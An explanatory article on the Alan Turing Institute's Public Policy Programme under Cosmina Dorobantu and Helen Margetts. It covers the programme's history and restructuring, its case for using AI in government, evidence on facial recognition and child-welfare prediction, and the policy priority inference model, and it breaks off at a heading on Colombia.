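# Cosmina Dorobantu and the Alan Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme

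## How Dorobantu and Margetts built the programme

The economist Cosmina Dorobantu and the political scientist Helen Margetts founded and led the Public Policy Programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). The programme opened in May 2018 and did research on AI for government and on the governance of AI. Dorobantu and Margetts both left in 2025. While there, they also wrote papers together about what governments could do with AI, including a 2019 comment in the journal *Nature* and a 2024 roadmap for public services.

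The institute is a few years older than the programme. In its 2014 Budget the British government promised £42 million over five years for a data science institute in memory of Alan Turing, and in 2017 it asked the institute to take on AI as well, according to *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a critical essay on Alec Muffett's blog. The institute's strategy document, *Turing 2.0* (2023), gives 2015 as the founding year and the British Library in London as the headquarters. Universities supplied much of the research staff. Turing fellows kept their main posts at universities and often spent no more than a couple of days a week at the institute.

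Margetts has a first degree in mathematics and worked as a computer scientist in the private sector before becoming an academic. She told Pearson, in *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, that nobody mentioned computers during her master's degree in politics and public administration, so she went looking for the systems she was sure government must be running. From 2011 to 2018 she directed the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department that studies the internet and society. Dorobantu, who has a doctorate in economics from Oxford, had spent five years at Google working on investment and business strategy for Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa. She had also co-founded Aurora Energy Research, a company that models energy markets, according to *Cosmina Dorobantu*, a biography on the website of ITIF, an American think tank.

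Much of what the two proposed for government relies on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to classify or predict. Margetts contrasts this with older government software, which followed written rules of the form "if this, then do that". A machine-learning system for catching fraud instead searches past cases for patterns that tend to go with fraud. Outsiders can read and dispute a written rule, but Margetts describes a system driven by data as "like a black box".

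Government also has an unusual supply of material for such systems in its transactional data, the records produced when people deal with the state, for instance by filing a tax return or claiming a benefit. Unlike surveys and official statistics, these records do not take a separate effort to compile, but researchers may not be able to access them.

### From an official's problem to a handover

*OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme*, the Oxford Internet Institute's launch announcement of 9 May 2018, names Margetts as programme director and does not mention Dorobantu. Dorobantu had joined the Turing Institute that January to set up the programme, and her early title was deputy director. She held that title when she described the working method in *Rethink government with data science and AI*, a slide presentation with figures from autumn 2019.

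Dorobantu and her colleagues began by meeting hundreds of policymakers, and they asked seven questions about each prospective project. They wanted to know what most worried the officials, why the officials could not resolve it themselves, whether the institute could help, what data the officials could get, what expertise they had in-house, how the project would affect society, and what ethical considerations it raised. The officials' problem came before the institute's abilities on the list, so a department with an interesting dataset but no pressing question would presumably not have got far.

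Questions about data and ethics could count against a project, as they did with early intervention for children at risk. In her 2019 slides, Dorobantu listed this first among the things AI might do for government. In a later interview with UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, she said she was "nowhere near convinced" that the data or the tools were good enough for decisions about children's lives. Local authorities hold records on the families they have already dealt with. Minorities are over-represented in those records, a middle-class white child at risk is less likely to appear in them, and the files describe harm but leave out what is good in a child's home. She said she would not dare tell a local authority that her team could build it such a system, though some private companies would.

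Out of the early meetings came four aims:

- to use data science and AI to inform policymaking;
- to improve the provision of public services;
- to build ethical foundations for the use of these technologies in policymaking;
- to contribute to the policy that governs how everyone else uses them.

The first two aims concern government's use of AI, and the last concerns its role as a regulator. Because all of them were in one programme, people who advised regulators worked alongside people who built models for departments.

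The programme hired seven people to run this. Dorobantu listed their fields as political science, economics, finance, philosophy and ethics, law, public policy and international relations. The list doesn't include computer science because she gave the team the job of linking government to the institute's researchers. In September 2019 the institute had more than 400 fellows, over 70 researchers on site and more than 25 research engineers. When a public body brought a problem, the team worked out what sort of problem it was, then oversaw academics from this larger group who did the technical work.

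Such a go-between could also carry methods from one department to another. Dorobantu told UKAuthority that officials who want a machine-learning system tend to adapt one that colleagues in their own department have built, when another department may have something closer to what they need. She added that getting the data for a project was still a problem.

The last step was to hand the work over. Dorobantu put it as "Train them up and hand it off to them", and this is largely why she prefers a research institute to a consultancy. She says a consultancy will build the same system for 20 departments. Her researchers wanted to build a system once and move on, so they had every reason to teach a department what others had already learned. Funding also mattered. The institute paid for the team with money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, and grants for specific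 programmes, which left enough slack to respond to requests reasonably quickly and do some projects for free.

In her 2019 slides, Dorobantu gave the background to this argument. Governments lacked experts of their own, could not match private salaries, had trouble evaluating the work they contracted out, and remembered earlier IT disasters. A department in that position has few people who can judge whether a system it buys is any good. A handover also requires staff who can take over the system. Dorobantu counted data scientists with LinkedIn profiles on 30 October 2019 and found 37 at the Department for Education and one at the Department of Health and Social Care. LinkedIn will have missed some, but a ministry with so few specialists would have struggled to maintain a model after the researchers left. She gave no figure for how many systems public bodies went on to run by themselves, so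 it is hard to know how often handovers worked.

### Growth, outputs and effects

By late 2019, 70 public-sector organisations had approached the programme for help. They included 13 government departments, 26 agencies and other public bodies, nine local authorities and eight police forces. The team had set up more than 25 projects involving over 65 academics from 10 universities.

Later counts are larger, though they do not all measure the same thing. Dorobantu's interview with UKAuthority, probably from 2022 since it describes one of the programme's ventures as still in its pilot, gives a figure of about 50 researchers. The ITIF biography, whose latest listed event is a panel in April 2024, lists more than 40 full-time employees and 70 affiliated researchers, and gives her title as co-director. When the London School of Economics hired her in September 2025, it reported that the programme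 had more than 55 full-time researchers and had "worked with" over 100 public organisations, including the United Nations and the World Bank (LSE, 2025). The 2019 figure is not directly comparable with that last one, because it counts organisations that asked for help. The staff had clearly grown, from a small team of brokers to a research group in its own right.

LSE, Dorobantu's employer, also calls the programme "the world's largest programme of research on AI for the public sector", but offers no comparison with programmes elsewhere. Dorobantu herself said in the UKAuthority interview that other countries had centres within universities but no national centre with researchers dedicated to government work.

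David Leslie, an ethics researcher at the institute, wrote the programme's best-known early publication, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (June 2019). It gives the public sector values, principles and a framework for governing AI projects. Dorobantu described it as the most comprehensive guidance of its kind in the world, and later named the programme's guidance on public-sector AI as the work she was proudest of. The programme and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, then jointly produced guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions.

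Online harm was another large area of the programme's work. The programme worked with Ofcom, the communications regulator, on the Online Harms Observatory, a dashboard of research findings. In August 2022 the two published an analysis of more than 2.3 million tweets, which found that seven in ten Premier League footballers had received abuse on Twitter. The institute also led the pilot of the AI Standards Hub, a joint venture with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory that shares knowledge about technical standards for AI. The programme's modelling work included a project on labour markets with the business department, and policy priority inference, a method for studying how public spending across policy areas affects development goals.

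LSE's publication list for Dorobantu includes three co-authored reports from these years. She wrote *AI in Financial Services* (2021) with Florian Ostmann. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), on the shared abilities regulators need to deal with AI, has six authors, including Margetts and Leslie. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government published the third, a 2024 report on AI governance and digital trade policy with eight authors, so it belongs more to her record than to the programme's. She also held advisory seats related to two of these subjects, on the AI forum of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority and on the trade department's panel on trade and the economy.

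In December 2024 the Alan Turing Institute reported that the Council of Europe had adopted a method, developed by Turing researchers, for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights. This is the clearest case of the programme influencing what governments do, though it comes from the institute's own list of the programme's impacts. Most research programmes can't show that an international body adopted a particular piece of their work, but the adoption does not establish that any AI system became safer or fairer. LSE claims more broadly that the research "informed" the Online Safety Act and "shaped" policymaking across the Global South, but does not say which finding altered which decision. The research could plausibly have influenced the Act through Ofcom, which enforces it. The ITIF biography cites praise for the programme as a model from the European Commission and the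 OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, which is evidence of its reputation rather than its influence on policy.

### The critics

By 2025 the institute had powerful critics, and some of their complaints bear on the programme. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine *Works in Progress*, argued in UnHerd (2025) that the Turing had been slow to see the importance of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and "often seemed to get lost in highly politicized ethics debates". He thought its defence team was more widely respected. Chalmers did not single out the Public Policy Programme, but he gave two examples of work that ministers wanted the institute to drop, and one of them, online safety, was among the programme's main subjects. An unnamed member of staff criticises the public policy programmes directly in the essay on Muffett's blog, saying that they have "some of the wooliest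 outputs imaginable".

Dorobantu's own material gives some support to the criticism about language models. Her 2019 presentation covers simulation, detection, forecasting and personalisation but not language models, although national newspapers had reported OpenAI's decision that year to hold back its GPT-2 model. The essay also mocks unremarkable surveys of public opinion, and the programme's list of impacts includes several possible examples, such as the finding that 87.4% of people in the UK were concerned about deepfakes affecting elections.

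The charge of woolliness is a poor fit for other parts of the record. Regulators co-produced some of the work, and the footballers study and the labour-market model dealt with specific questions that can be answered wrongly. The essay also describes the institute as a "taxpayer-subsidised technology consultancy", forecasting flight demand for British Airways and improving game recommendations for Samsung. That doesn't resemble this team, which took its problems from public bodies and did some of the work for free.

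The programme's speed is harder to judge. Dorobantu said it responded reasonably quickly. According to the essay, a former government insider waited 18 months for Covid analysis from the institute that a competent team could have finished in a month. The insider did not say which part of the institute was responsible, and neither side has published turnaround times.

### Restructuring and departure

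The institute's troubles began well before ministers intervened over defence. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* reported that a five-year review in 2024 saw clear value in the institute's work but called its governance a "hindrance". At the end of that year staff sent the leadership a letter of no confidence. In a House of Lords debate in May 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Science and Innovation* (2025), Lord Clement-Jones said that the institute was shutting at least 21 projects and that three of its four science and innovation directors had resigned. The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied that the review had found the institute spread thinly across a broad area and that its new strategy would put more resources into fewer subjects. The Public Policy Programme, which took requests from police forces, ministries and UN agencies,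 was an obvious example of that breadth.

Margetts stepped down in June 2025, after the cuts had begun. The following month Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair asking that its non-defence activity be "reoriented" towards defence, national security and sovereign AI capabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. In early September the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation, when around 50 of the institute's more than 400 staff were at risk of redundancy, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). The restructuring eventually closed, spun out or completed 78 research projects.

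On 3 September a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's view of the programme's "potential closure", given "the recent departure of both co-directors". Vallance replied on 19 September that the institute was independent and was consulting internally on how to concentrate on fewer projects (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). He neither confirmed nor denied a closure. By then LSE had announced Dorobantu's appointment as Professor in Practice in its Data Science Institute, where she would help shape a new Global Institute for Technology and Society. Margetts had moved there too, as senior adviser and visiting professor.

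The programme seems to have wound down without an announcement, but it is unclear whether it formally closed. In spring 2026 its pages on the Alan Turing Institute's website were still online with no closure notice, and the latest impact they listed was from February 2025. The institute's main research menu listed defence and national security, environment and sustainability, health, and fundamental research. It also linked to "other research programmes", but did not name public policy.

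The institute has since moved further from the programme's subject. In April 2026 a midterm review for UKRI concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", though it recognised clear evidence of scientific excellence. The panel recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* set a September 2026 deadline for a plan, with an independent assessment to follow. On 30 November 2026 Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money and an institute on the right trajectory. Its timing fits the promised assessment. This review assessed the institute under its new direction, more than a year after Dorobantu and Margetts had left.

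## The 2019 case for data-driven public services

In their April 2019 *Nature* comment, *Rethink government with AI*, Margetts and Dorobantu (2019) urged policymakers to use data to make public services responsive, efficient and fair. Later that month, Flood (2019) summarised and quoted the argument for public-sector readers in *Could AI be the only way to deliver truly personalised citizen services?* Dorobantu gave researchers a longer version in her 2019 slides, which have almost the same title as the comment.

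Margetts and Dorobantu argue that governments look at the wrong data. Ministries rely on surveys and official statistics and have "no tradition" of using transactional data. Flood reports their example of a vehicle-licensing authority, which has records of what car a person drives, how often the police stop them, how many accidents they have had and whether they pay road tax on time. The authority keeps these records to run the licensing system, but someone trying to prevent road deaths could search them for what tends to come before a crash.

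With such data, they argued, governments could fit services to individuals, make better forecasts and send inspectors where problems are likely. They could also simulate a policy before adopting it, as the Bank of England was doing with a model of the UK housing market. These uses depend on how well the records represent the population. Transactional data covers only the people who deal with an agency and what the agency chose to record, a limitation that is minor for road tax but serious for child protection.

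### Five headings

Dorobantu sorts the uses of AI in government into five categories: simulation and evaluation, measurement and detection, prediction and forecasting, personalisation, and ethics and governance. She sets them against eight policy areas, from health to transport, to show that the same tasks come up in every department. *DigiTranScope Autumn Institute 2020* (Scholten, Craglia and colleagues, 2020) summarises an October 2020 talk in which she applied the scheme to Covid-19. Her examples were the effects of lockdowns, health misinformation, the location of the next outbreak, treatment plans, and the full impact of contact-tracing apps.

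In *AI for policy*, Dorobantu and Margetts (2021) kept the five headings and explained each one. Ethics and governance concerns how to do the other four. Simulation, which means trying out a policy in a model of the economy or society, uses different methods from the other three, which mostly apply machine learning to records of what people have done.

Measurement and detection means finding out what is happening now, when official statistics can take months or years to arrive. The example in Dorobantu's slides is the programme's research on online hate speech. People label a sample of social media posts as abusive or not, and software trained on those labels then sorts far more posts than any team could read. This produces an estimate of how much abuse there is and where it appears, which a regulator can use to decide how to respond. The estimate depends on how abuse is defined, and Dorobantu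 put "What is online abuse?" at the top of the project's list of unknowns.

Detection can also identify individual cases to investigate. *Rethinking AI for Good Governance* (Margetts, 2022) describes a system at the US Securities and Exchange Commission that flags companies that may be manipulating their reported earnings. It works from companies' past filings, using signs such as restated earnings and earlier enforcement actions.

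Prediction and forecasting use past cases with known outcomes to produce a probability or a ranking. A food safety regulator could use old inspection results to list the restaurants likely to fail their next inspection, and inspectors would visit those first. The example in the slides is a Turing project to predict London's air quality for policymakers and citizens, so pedestrians might use the forecast to choose a quieter street.

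Flood reports the inspection idea as a replacement for choosing sites at random. That would save visits, but a regulator should probably keep some random inspections. If inspectors visit only the restaurants the model ranks as risky, they learn nothing about the ones it ranks as safe and have no independent sample to check the model against.

Personalisation uses one person's records to produce a recommendation for that person. Dorobantu and Margetts suggest treatment plans and packages of social care, which a doctor or care worker would presumably approve. This is the least developed of the headings. The essay's example is Netflix's film recommendations, and the slides also use private companies as examples here. Netflix finds out within hours whether a viewer watched the film, and a bad suggestion wastes an evening. A council may wait years to learn whether a care package was right, and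 the person receiving it can't easily go elsewhere. Margetts similarly argues that a biased decision about a prison sentence or a benefit claim is far more serious than a firm's unfair targeting of customers, which may cause offence.

### Why governments would struggle

Ministers were interested in data science and AI. Dorobantu counted 15 UK government announcements that mentioned either one in 2015 and 271 in 2018, though the counts don't show how much the government used them. She still expected AI to run into the four problems that had hampered earlier government computer systems: scarce expertise, low pay, trouble judging contractors and memories of past failures.

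These four problems can make one another worse. Low pay keeps specialists away, a department without them buys some bad systems, and the failures make the next group of officials wary. Margetts notes that the British Post Office built a pioneering programmable computer in 1943, but in later decades many governments handed their systems to outside suppliers in contracts so large that they "stripped digital expertise from the government". She adds that in 2020 critics faulted the US border agency because it could not explain the failure rates of its biometric scanners, whose technology belonged to the supplier.

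Margetts also cites a more encouraging study of American federal agencies, which found that 45% of those it examined had experimented with AI by 2020 and that the agencies had built more than half of the applications themselves. That suggests a government can fix its shortage of expertise by hiring.

### Facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival

Under the ethics heading, Dorobantu described a trial of live facial recognition that London's Metropolitan Police ran at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, which she said had a "ZERO success rate". The technology compares faces in a video feed with a watch list and alerts an officer when two look sufficiently alike. At an event with over a million visitors, the system produced 35 matches, of which 30 were clearly wrong. Officers stopped the other five people and checked their identities. Only one was the person on the list, but the list was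 out of date and the police no longer wanted that person.

One correct match in 35 is 2.9%, or one in five counting only the people stopped. Sky News' *Police facial recognition trial led to 'erroneous arrest'* (2017) instead reported roughly 35 false matches plus one correct match, which makes 2.8%. It also reported a wrongful arrest. According to Identity Week's *UK police deny false face recognition arrest claim*, the police said that officers had spoken to the person but made no arrest.

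The 2.9% is the share of alerts, not of all faces scanned, that the system got right. The Register's *Zero arrests, 2 correct matches, no criminals* (2018) warned against confusing the two when campaigners published a 98% "false positive rate" for the force. Nearly everyone who passes a camera triggers no alert. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 people, 34 false alerts would mean an error for about one face in 2,900. Very few people in a crowd are on a watch list, so even rare errors can outnumber the correct matches. The figure also excludes wanted people who walked past unnoticed, and it doesn't reflect the checks by officers, who seem to have rejected 30 of the false matches before stopping anyone.

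A facial recognition system can have a tiny error rate per face and still catch nobody. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that rail police in London spent £320,000 on a 2026 trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

Dorobantu's verdict was fair to the 2017 system but does not describe the current one, whose results at the carnival itself are very different. In 2025 the system produced 97 alerts that led to 61 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Carnival sees a reduction in serious violence as officers make 528 arrests*. Some of the other alerts were also correct, since officers stopped registered sex offenders to check that they were obeying their conditions. In 2026 facial recognition contributed to 121 of the 636 arrests, according to International Business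 Times UK's *Notting Hill Carnival Sees 636 Arrests With Drugs, Sex Offences and Assaults* (2026).

Her other concerns do not depend on accuracy. She listed the issues in the Information Commissioner's investigation of police facial recognition, including transparency, proportionality, data storage and whether the technology works equally well for everyone. In 2026 a court found the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition compatible with human rights law, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

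Whether facial recognition is equally accurate across racial groups is still in dispute. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reported that the force scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and had ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would give eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, and if 30% were, about once in 600 times.

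A small sample can't show that a system is unbiased, as a British professor objected in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. Better evidence comes from the National Physical Laboratory, which had a group of known people pass the cameras 4,000 times. Because the testers knew who everyone was, they could count misses as well as false alerts. The Metropolitan Police says the laboratory found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the settings the force uses.

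### Whether data can expose official bias

The boldest claim in the 2019 argument is that machine learning could help make government fairer. Flood quotes Margetts and Dorobantu saying that the biases it reveals "have existed for centuries in governance systems", and that "laying them bare" could help to overcome them. An official's prejudice is hard to see because it is spread over thousands of decisions. A model that learns from those decisions will tend to repeat the prejudice, but a tester can run the same case through it twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and measure the difference. Margetts and Dorobantu drew a comparison with driverless cars, which people expect to be safer than human drivers. Society might likewise tolerate less bias from a government that uses AI than from officials. By 2021 Dorobantu and Margetts were saying that reducing human bias could be AI's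 most important contribution to the public good, if people made it a priority.

The idea that data exposes bias has some support. Margetts recalls that in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in COMPAS, a system that gives American judges a score for how likely an offender is to reoffend. The finding set off a long argument, but the scores were easier to audit than judges' hunches would have been.

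But bias can be exposed only if someone keeps the right records. The Metropolitan Police said in 2018 that it would not record the ethnicity of the people its system identified, according to The Register, so its own figures could not have revealed a racial pattern. Bias is harder to detect when it is in the outcomes themselves. If investigators have always looked hardest at one group, they will have found more fraud there, and a model that flags the same group will look accurate when checked against their files.

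Amsterdam tested the argument in practice with Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 data points and was trained on historical cases, and an employee checked the flagged applications, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. The city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, audited the system extensively for bias and asked welfare recipients to comment on the design, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that the city allowed to observe the project. The city revised the model after testing revealed bias. Some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and the city dropped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

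The data exposed bias in Amsterdam twice, and the city still could not remove it. This is a serious problem for the 2019 argument, because few public bodies will try harder than Amsterdam did. But it doesn't show that the model was worse than the staff. Dropping the model presumably left staff to choose whom to investigate by their own judgement, which was Margetts and Dorobantu's original concern.

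### Predicting which children are at risk

The comment also raised the possibility of predictions about individual children. According to Flood, machine learning might identify those likely to drop out of school or come to harm, so that authorities could "target scarce resources". But Dorobantu later told UKAuthority that she would not dare offer a council this kind of system, at least "at this point".

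Dorobantu (2022) had already examined the problem in more detail in *Machine learning in children's social care*, a set of slides from a 2020 winter school. She proposed four tests for the data. It should mirror the population, give a full view of the thing being modelled, be up to date, and be free of human bias and error. She objected that council records over-represent minorities and leave out a family's strengths, which means they fail the first two tests. The Notting Hill watch list failed the third. She also distinguished descriptive analysis, which finds patterns, from predictive analysis. One of her eight recommendations was to use data to understand why families need social care, which a council could do without scoring any child.

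Margetts explains why a risk score for one child is more controversial than a forecast for a whole town, such as how many childcare places it will need. The town forecast can be useful even if it is wrong about many individuals. When a model puts a particular child's risk of abuse at 65%, it is unclear what a social worker should do with the number. She adds that the best-known system, in Pittsburgh, could draw on records of families' dealings with all kinds of state agencies, and that local authorities rarely have such records.

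British evidence from 2020 supports Dorobantu's caution. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research body, built models for four English councils to predict whether children's cases would escalate. On average they missed four out of five of the children at risk, and six in ten of their warnings were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. At those rates, if 100 children were at risk, a model would identify 20 of them and wrongly flag 30 others. Adding the text of social workers' reports did not reliably help. The models were also predicting councils' later decisions, such as putting a child on a protection plan, so even a model with a perfect score would not necessarily have identified the children who came to harm.

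The best evidence on the other side comes from an American randomised trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Some child protection workers in the trial could see an algorithm's output when deciding which reports to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 cases or decisions, and Grimon and Mills report that hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower with the tool. Surveillance of Black children fell, and disadvantaged groups benefited most. The workers also paid better attention to information that complemented the algorithm's. Grimon and Mills thank Rhema Vaithianathan, who has built such tools, for her support, but a Princeton research centre provided the funding.

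This result is hard to reconcile with the view that such tools must make racial disparities worse. It conflicts less with the English study, which tested the accuracy of models by themselves. Grimon and Mills tested workers who had a tool and counted injured children, and a model with many errors might still help a worker who knows when to ignore it. Part of Dorobantu's objection still applies, because she was talking about the records British councils hold, and success at an American agency doesn't show that those records are good enough.

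Many councils have gone ahead anyway. One study found 53 in the UK using predictive systems in child and family welfare, some of them to flag families at risk of debt or homelessness, according to the University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care*. Data can reveal bias only if the people who build and study these systems look for it. In *Beware the algorithm*, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026) reviewed 37 studies of such tools and found that most gave little information about error rates and rarely looked at bias or at the harm false alarms do to families.

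## Models that connect policy areas

Most of the tools in the 2019 case serve one department at a time. A food inspector, for example, can use a list of risky restaurants without knowing the education ministry's plans. Dorobantu's more ambitious idea is that AI could help officials see how their policies affect those of other departments, which plan separately. The idea appears in her 2019 slides and in most of what she has since written with Margetts.

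Covid-19 became Dorobantu and Margetts's main example. They wrote in 2021 that policies meant to protect health had affected virtually every other area, from education and law enforcement to the economy and the environment. When ministers are deciding whether to close schools, an epidemic model can estimate how many infections the closure would prevent, and an economic model can estimate how much work parents would miss. But separate models leave out how health and the economy affect each other. People who fear infection spend less whatever the government orders, and people who are short of money may go to work while ill.

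Dorobantu and Margetts think the human brain is "poorly equipped" to trace such effects, especially when much is uncertain. They would rather have AI help with that than compete with people at the board game Go.

### The argument of 2022

They developed the idea with Ben MacArthur, who works in mathematics and medicine at the University of Southampton. *Resilient government requires data science reform*, which MacArthur, Dorobantu and Margetts published in August 2022, traced the problem to the 1980s. Governments had once valued resilience (the ability to absorb a shock and carry on), particularly in wartime. Many then adopted "new public management", which brought private-sector practices into the state and put saving money first. They split large departments into agencies and gave work to contractors. Contracts and privacy law then made it harder to move data between these organisations.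 Technology projects also shifted from trying new things to automating routine tasks and saving on staff, so governments lost expertise.

This history is plausible but short. MacArthur and colleagues do not compare governments that went through these reforms with those that avoided them, so they can't show how much the reforms contributed to failures during the pandemic.

They also object to the usual aim of AI research, which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described in 1968 as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. They accept that this aim has produced remarkable results in strategy games and medical diagnosis. But companies carried out or funded much of this work with their own concerns in mind, and a method that helps a firm maximise profit may not suit a government. Policy problems often have no clear objective or right answer. No one person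 could solve them, so it is not obvious that a machine that imitates one person's intelligence would help.

OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, which complicates the argument. A language model learns by imitating human writing, yet it can draw on medicine, law and economics in a single answer, which few people can. It still can't supply an objective that everyone accepts. Dorobantu and Margetts kept to their position in *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, published with Bright in 2024, which repeated that AI for policy should do "what humans cannot do well".

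### Transferring insight and combining models

MacArthur and colleagues propose three principles for data science in government: transfer insight between policy areas while protecting privacy, combine different models, and model causes.

Governments often have little data on the question they need to answer, and MacArthur and colleagues doubt that collecting more will solve this. They suggest transfer learning, which adapts what a model has learned in one setting for use in another. For example, a model of hospital demand built in a region with good records could be the starting point for a region with poor ones. To protect privacy, they recommend tools such as synthetic data, which are artificial records that keep the statistical patterns of real ones. They also want citizens to help design how governments collect data, and cite ZOE, a citizen science project that helped scientists and policymakers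 learn quickly about new Covid symptoms.

They concede that policymakers do not yet use transfer learning widely. The borrowed pattern will mislead policymakers if the two regions differ in some way that the records don't capture.

To deal with conflicting advice, MacArthur and colleagues propose an ensemble, a set of different models whose outputs are combined. Specialists could train separate models on health, economic and other data that are hard to merge. The individual models need not be very accurate, so a team can add new ones and drop old ones quickly. They cite the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used an ensemble to forecast Covid cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Combining models helps when they make different mistakes. If one forecast is 100 too high and another is 80 too low, their average is only 10 too high, but averaging doesn't reduce the error if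 both are 100 too high.

The American example was an easier problem than the one ministers faced, because its models all forecast the same things. A health model forecasts deaths and an economic model forecasts jobs, so an average of the two means nothing until someone decides how to weigh deaths against jobs. Combining the models in an ensemble doesn't settle how to weigh them. It also doesn't link them so that infections in the health model change how people work and spend in the economic model.

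### Pearl's ladder of causation

MacArthur and colleagues say that understanding causes is arguably more important for policy than prediction. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

Suppose a council finds that pupils who go to school breakfast clubs miss more lessons than other pupils. This association may help the council forecast absences. But the schools that opened clubs may already have had poor attendance, in which case closing the clubs would probably make it worse. An intervention question is about the effect of an action, such as how absences would change if the council opened a club in every school. A counterfactual question is about how the past could have been different, such as whether a school with a club would have had more absences last year without it.

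A purely associative model could predict the absences well without showing the council whether breakfast clubs help. MacArthur and colleagues therefore say that such models can find patterns in administrative records but should not determine policy or inform sensitive, high-stakes decisions, even if someone later interprets how they work. They prefer causal models to black boxes, "no matter how accurate" the black boxes are.

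The rule is sound for choosing a policy but too strict for some everyday decisions. An inspector deciding where to go next needs to know which restaurant is likely to fail, but doesn't need to know why. The American child protection trial also suggests that researchers can use a predictive tool responsibly by running a randomised trial of giving it to staff. Such a trial provides evidence about the effect of giving staff the tool, even if the tool itself has learned only associations.

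### Agent computing

Some policies are too large to test in a trial. A government cannot, for example, close a randomly chosen half of its economy. For such policies, Dorobantu proposes agent computing, in which researchers simulate a system by modelling each person, firm or other actor in it and letting them interact.

Dorobantu used traffic to explain the difference. An older model calculates traffic density from the population, the roads and the state of the economy. An agent model has individual vehicles on individual roads, and jams form as the vehicles get in one another's way. Her larger example, which she credited to the researcher Rob Axtell, replicates the American private sector with 120 million workers and six million firms. Each month, three million workers change jobs and 100,000 firms start up. She said that researchers could run experiments on such a replica "without hurting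 anyone". In 2021 she and Margetts wrote more cautiously that research was moving towards full digital replicas of economies and societies.

This approach suits the pandemic problem because one simulated person can catch a disease, miss work and spend less. Health and the economy then affect each other through that person's behaviour. But the modeller has to specify the behaviour, and quite different rules can produce similar totals.

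### How policy priority inference works

The programme's main example was policy priority inference, which applies agent computing to public spending on development goals. Dorobantu presented it in her 2019 slides but did not create it. Gonzalo Castañeda, Florian Chávez-Juárez and Omar Guerrero published the underlying model in 2018 in *How do governments determine policy priorities?* The Turing Institute, where Guerrero worked, and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) supported its development into a tool for governments, according to UNDP's *Supercharging sustainable development with a new Policy Priority Tool from the Turing* (2020).

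The tool deals with the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that UN members set for 2030. Governments track them with hundreds of indicators, such as school test scores and access to sanitation. *Policy priority inference* (Guerrero and Castañeda, 2020) describes a version of the tool for Mexico.

1. The researchers collect indicators and set a target for each. They used 141 Mexican indicators for 2006 to 2016 and rescaled them from 0 to 1, with higher numbers better. Government programmes could act directly on 91 of them. The rest, such as GDP per head, could change only indirectly.
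2. They estimate spillovers from how the indicators changed together over the years. In the simulation, a rise in one indicator then makes a rise in another more or less likely.
3. A simulated government divides its budget. It favours indicators that are far from their targets and gives less to programmes where it has caught officials wasting money. Each programme's weight is G^(1+H), where G is the gap and H is the record of detected waste, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With a gap of 0.5, a programme with a clean record gets a weight of 0.5, and one with the worst record gets 0.25.
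4. A simulated official runs each programme and decides how much of the money to use properly. Officials gain status if their indicator improves more than others do, but they also gain from shirking or diverting funds. They learn by trial and error, so an official who wasted more last time and benefited will waste more again. The chance of getting caught is higher for those who waste more than their colleagues, and it also depends on how well the country monitors corruption.
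5. The indicators change. Well-used money and helpful spillovers raise the chance that an indicator grows. If it does, its new value is I + α(T − I), where I is the current value, T the target and α a growth factor. An indicator at 0.4 with a target of 0.8 and a growth factor of 0.1 would rise to 0.44. The government then looks at the new gaps and divides the budget again.

Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, note that spillovers also encourage officials to free-ride. An official whose indicator is rising because of someone else's programme can waste money and still look competent.

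Before using the model to look ahead, Guerrero and Castañeda adjust its growth factors until the simulated indicators reach their real historical values at the same time. These factors cover everything the model leaves out, including firms, households and international organisations. The researchers can then change the budget or the targets and measure how long each indicator takes to reach its target.

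In one Mexican experiment, the researchers took 10% of the money from every indicator and gave it to a chosen few. When they chose the indicators with the most helpful spillovers, the average target was met 1.29 months sooner. A search algorithm that tried many combinations in the full model found a better set, which saved 2.25 months. Of the 34 indicators in that set, 14 had spillovers that were harmful on balance, so a map of the connections alone would have been a poor guide. Even the larger gain was small, at less than 2% of the more than ten years that the average target took to reach in another run.

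### The Colombia figure

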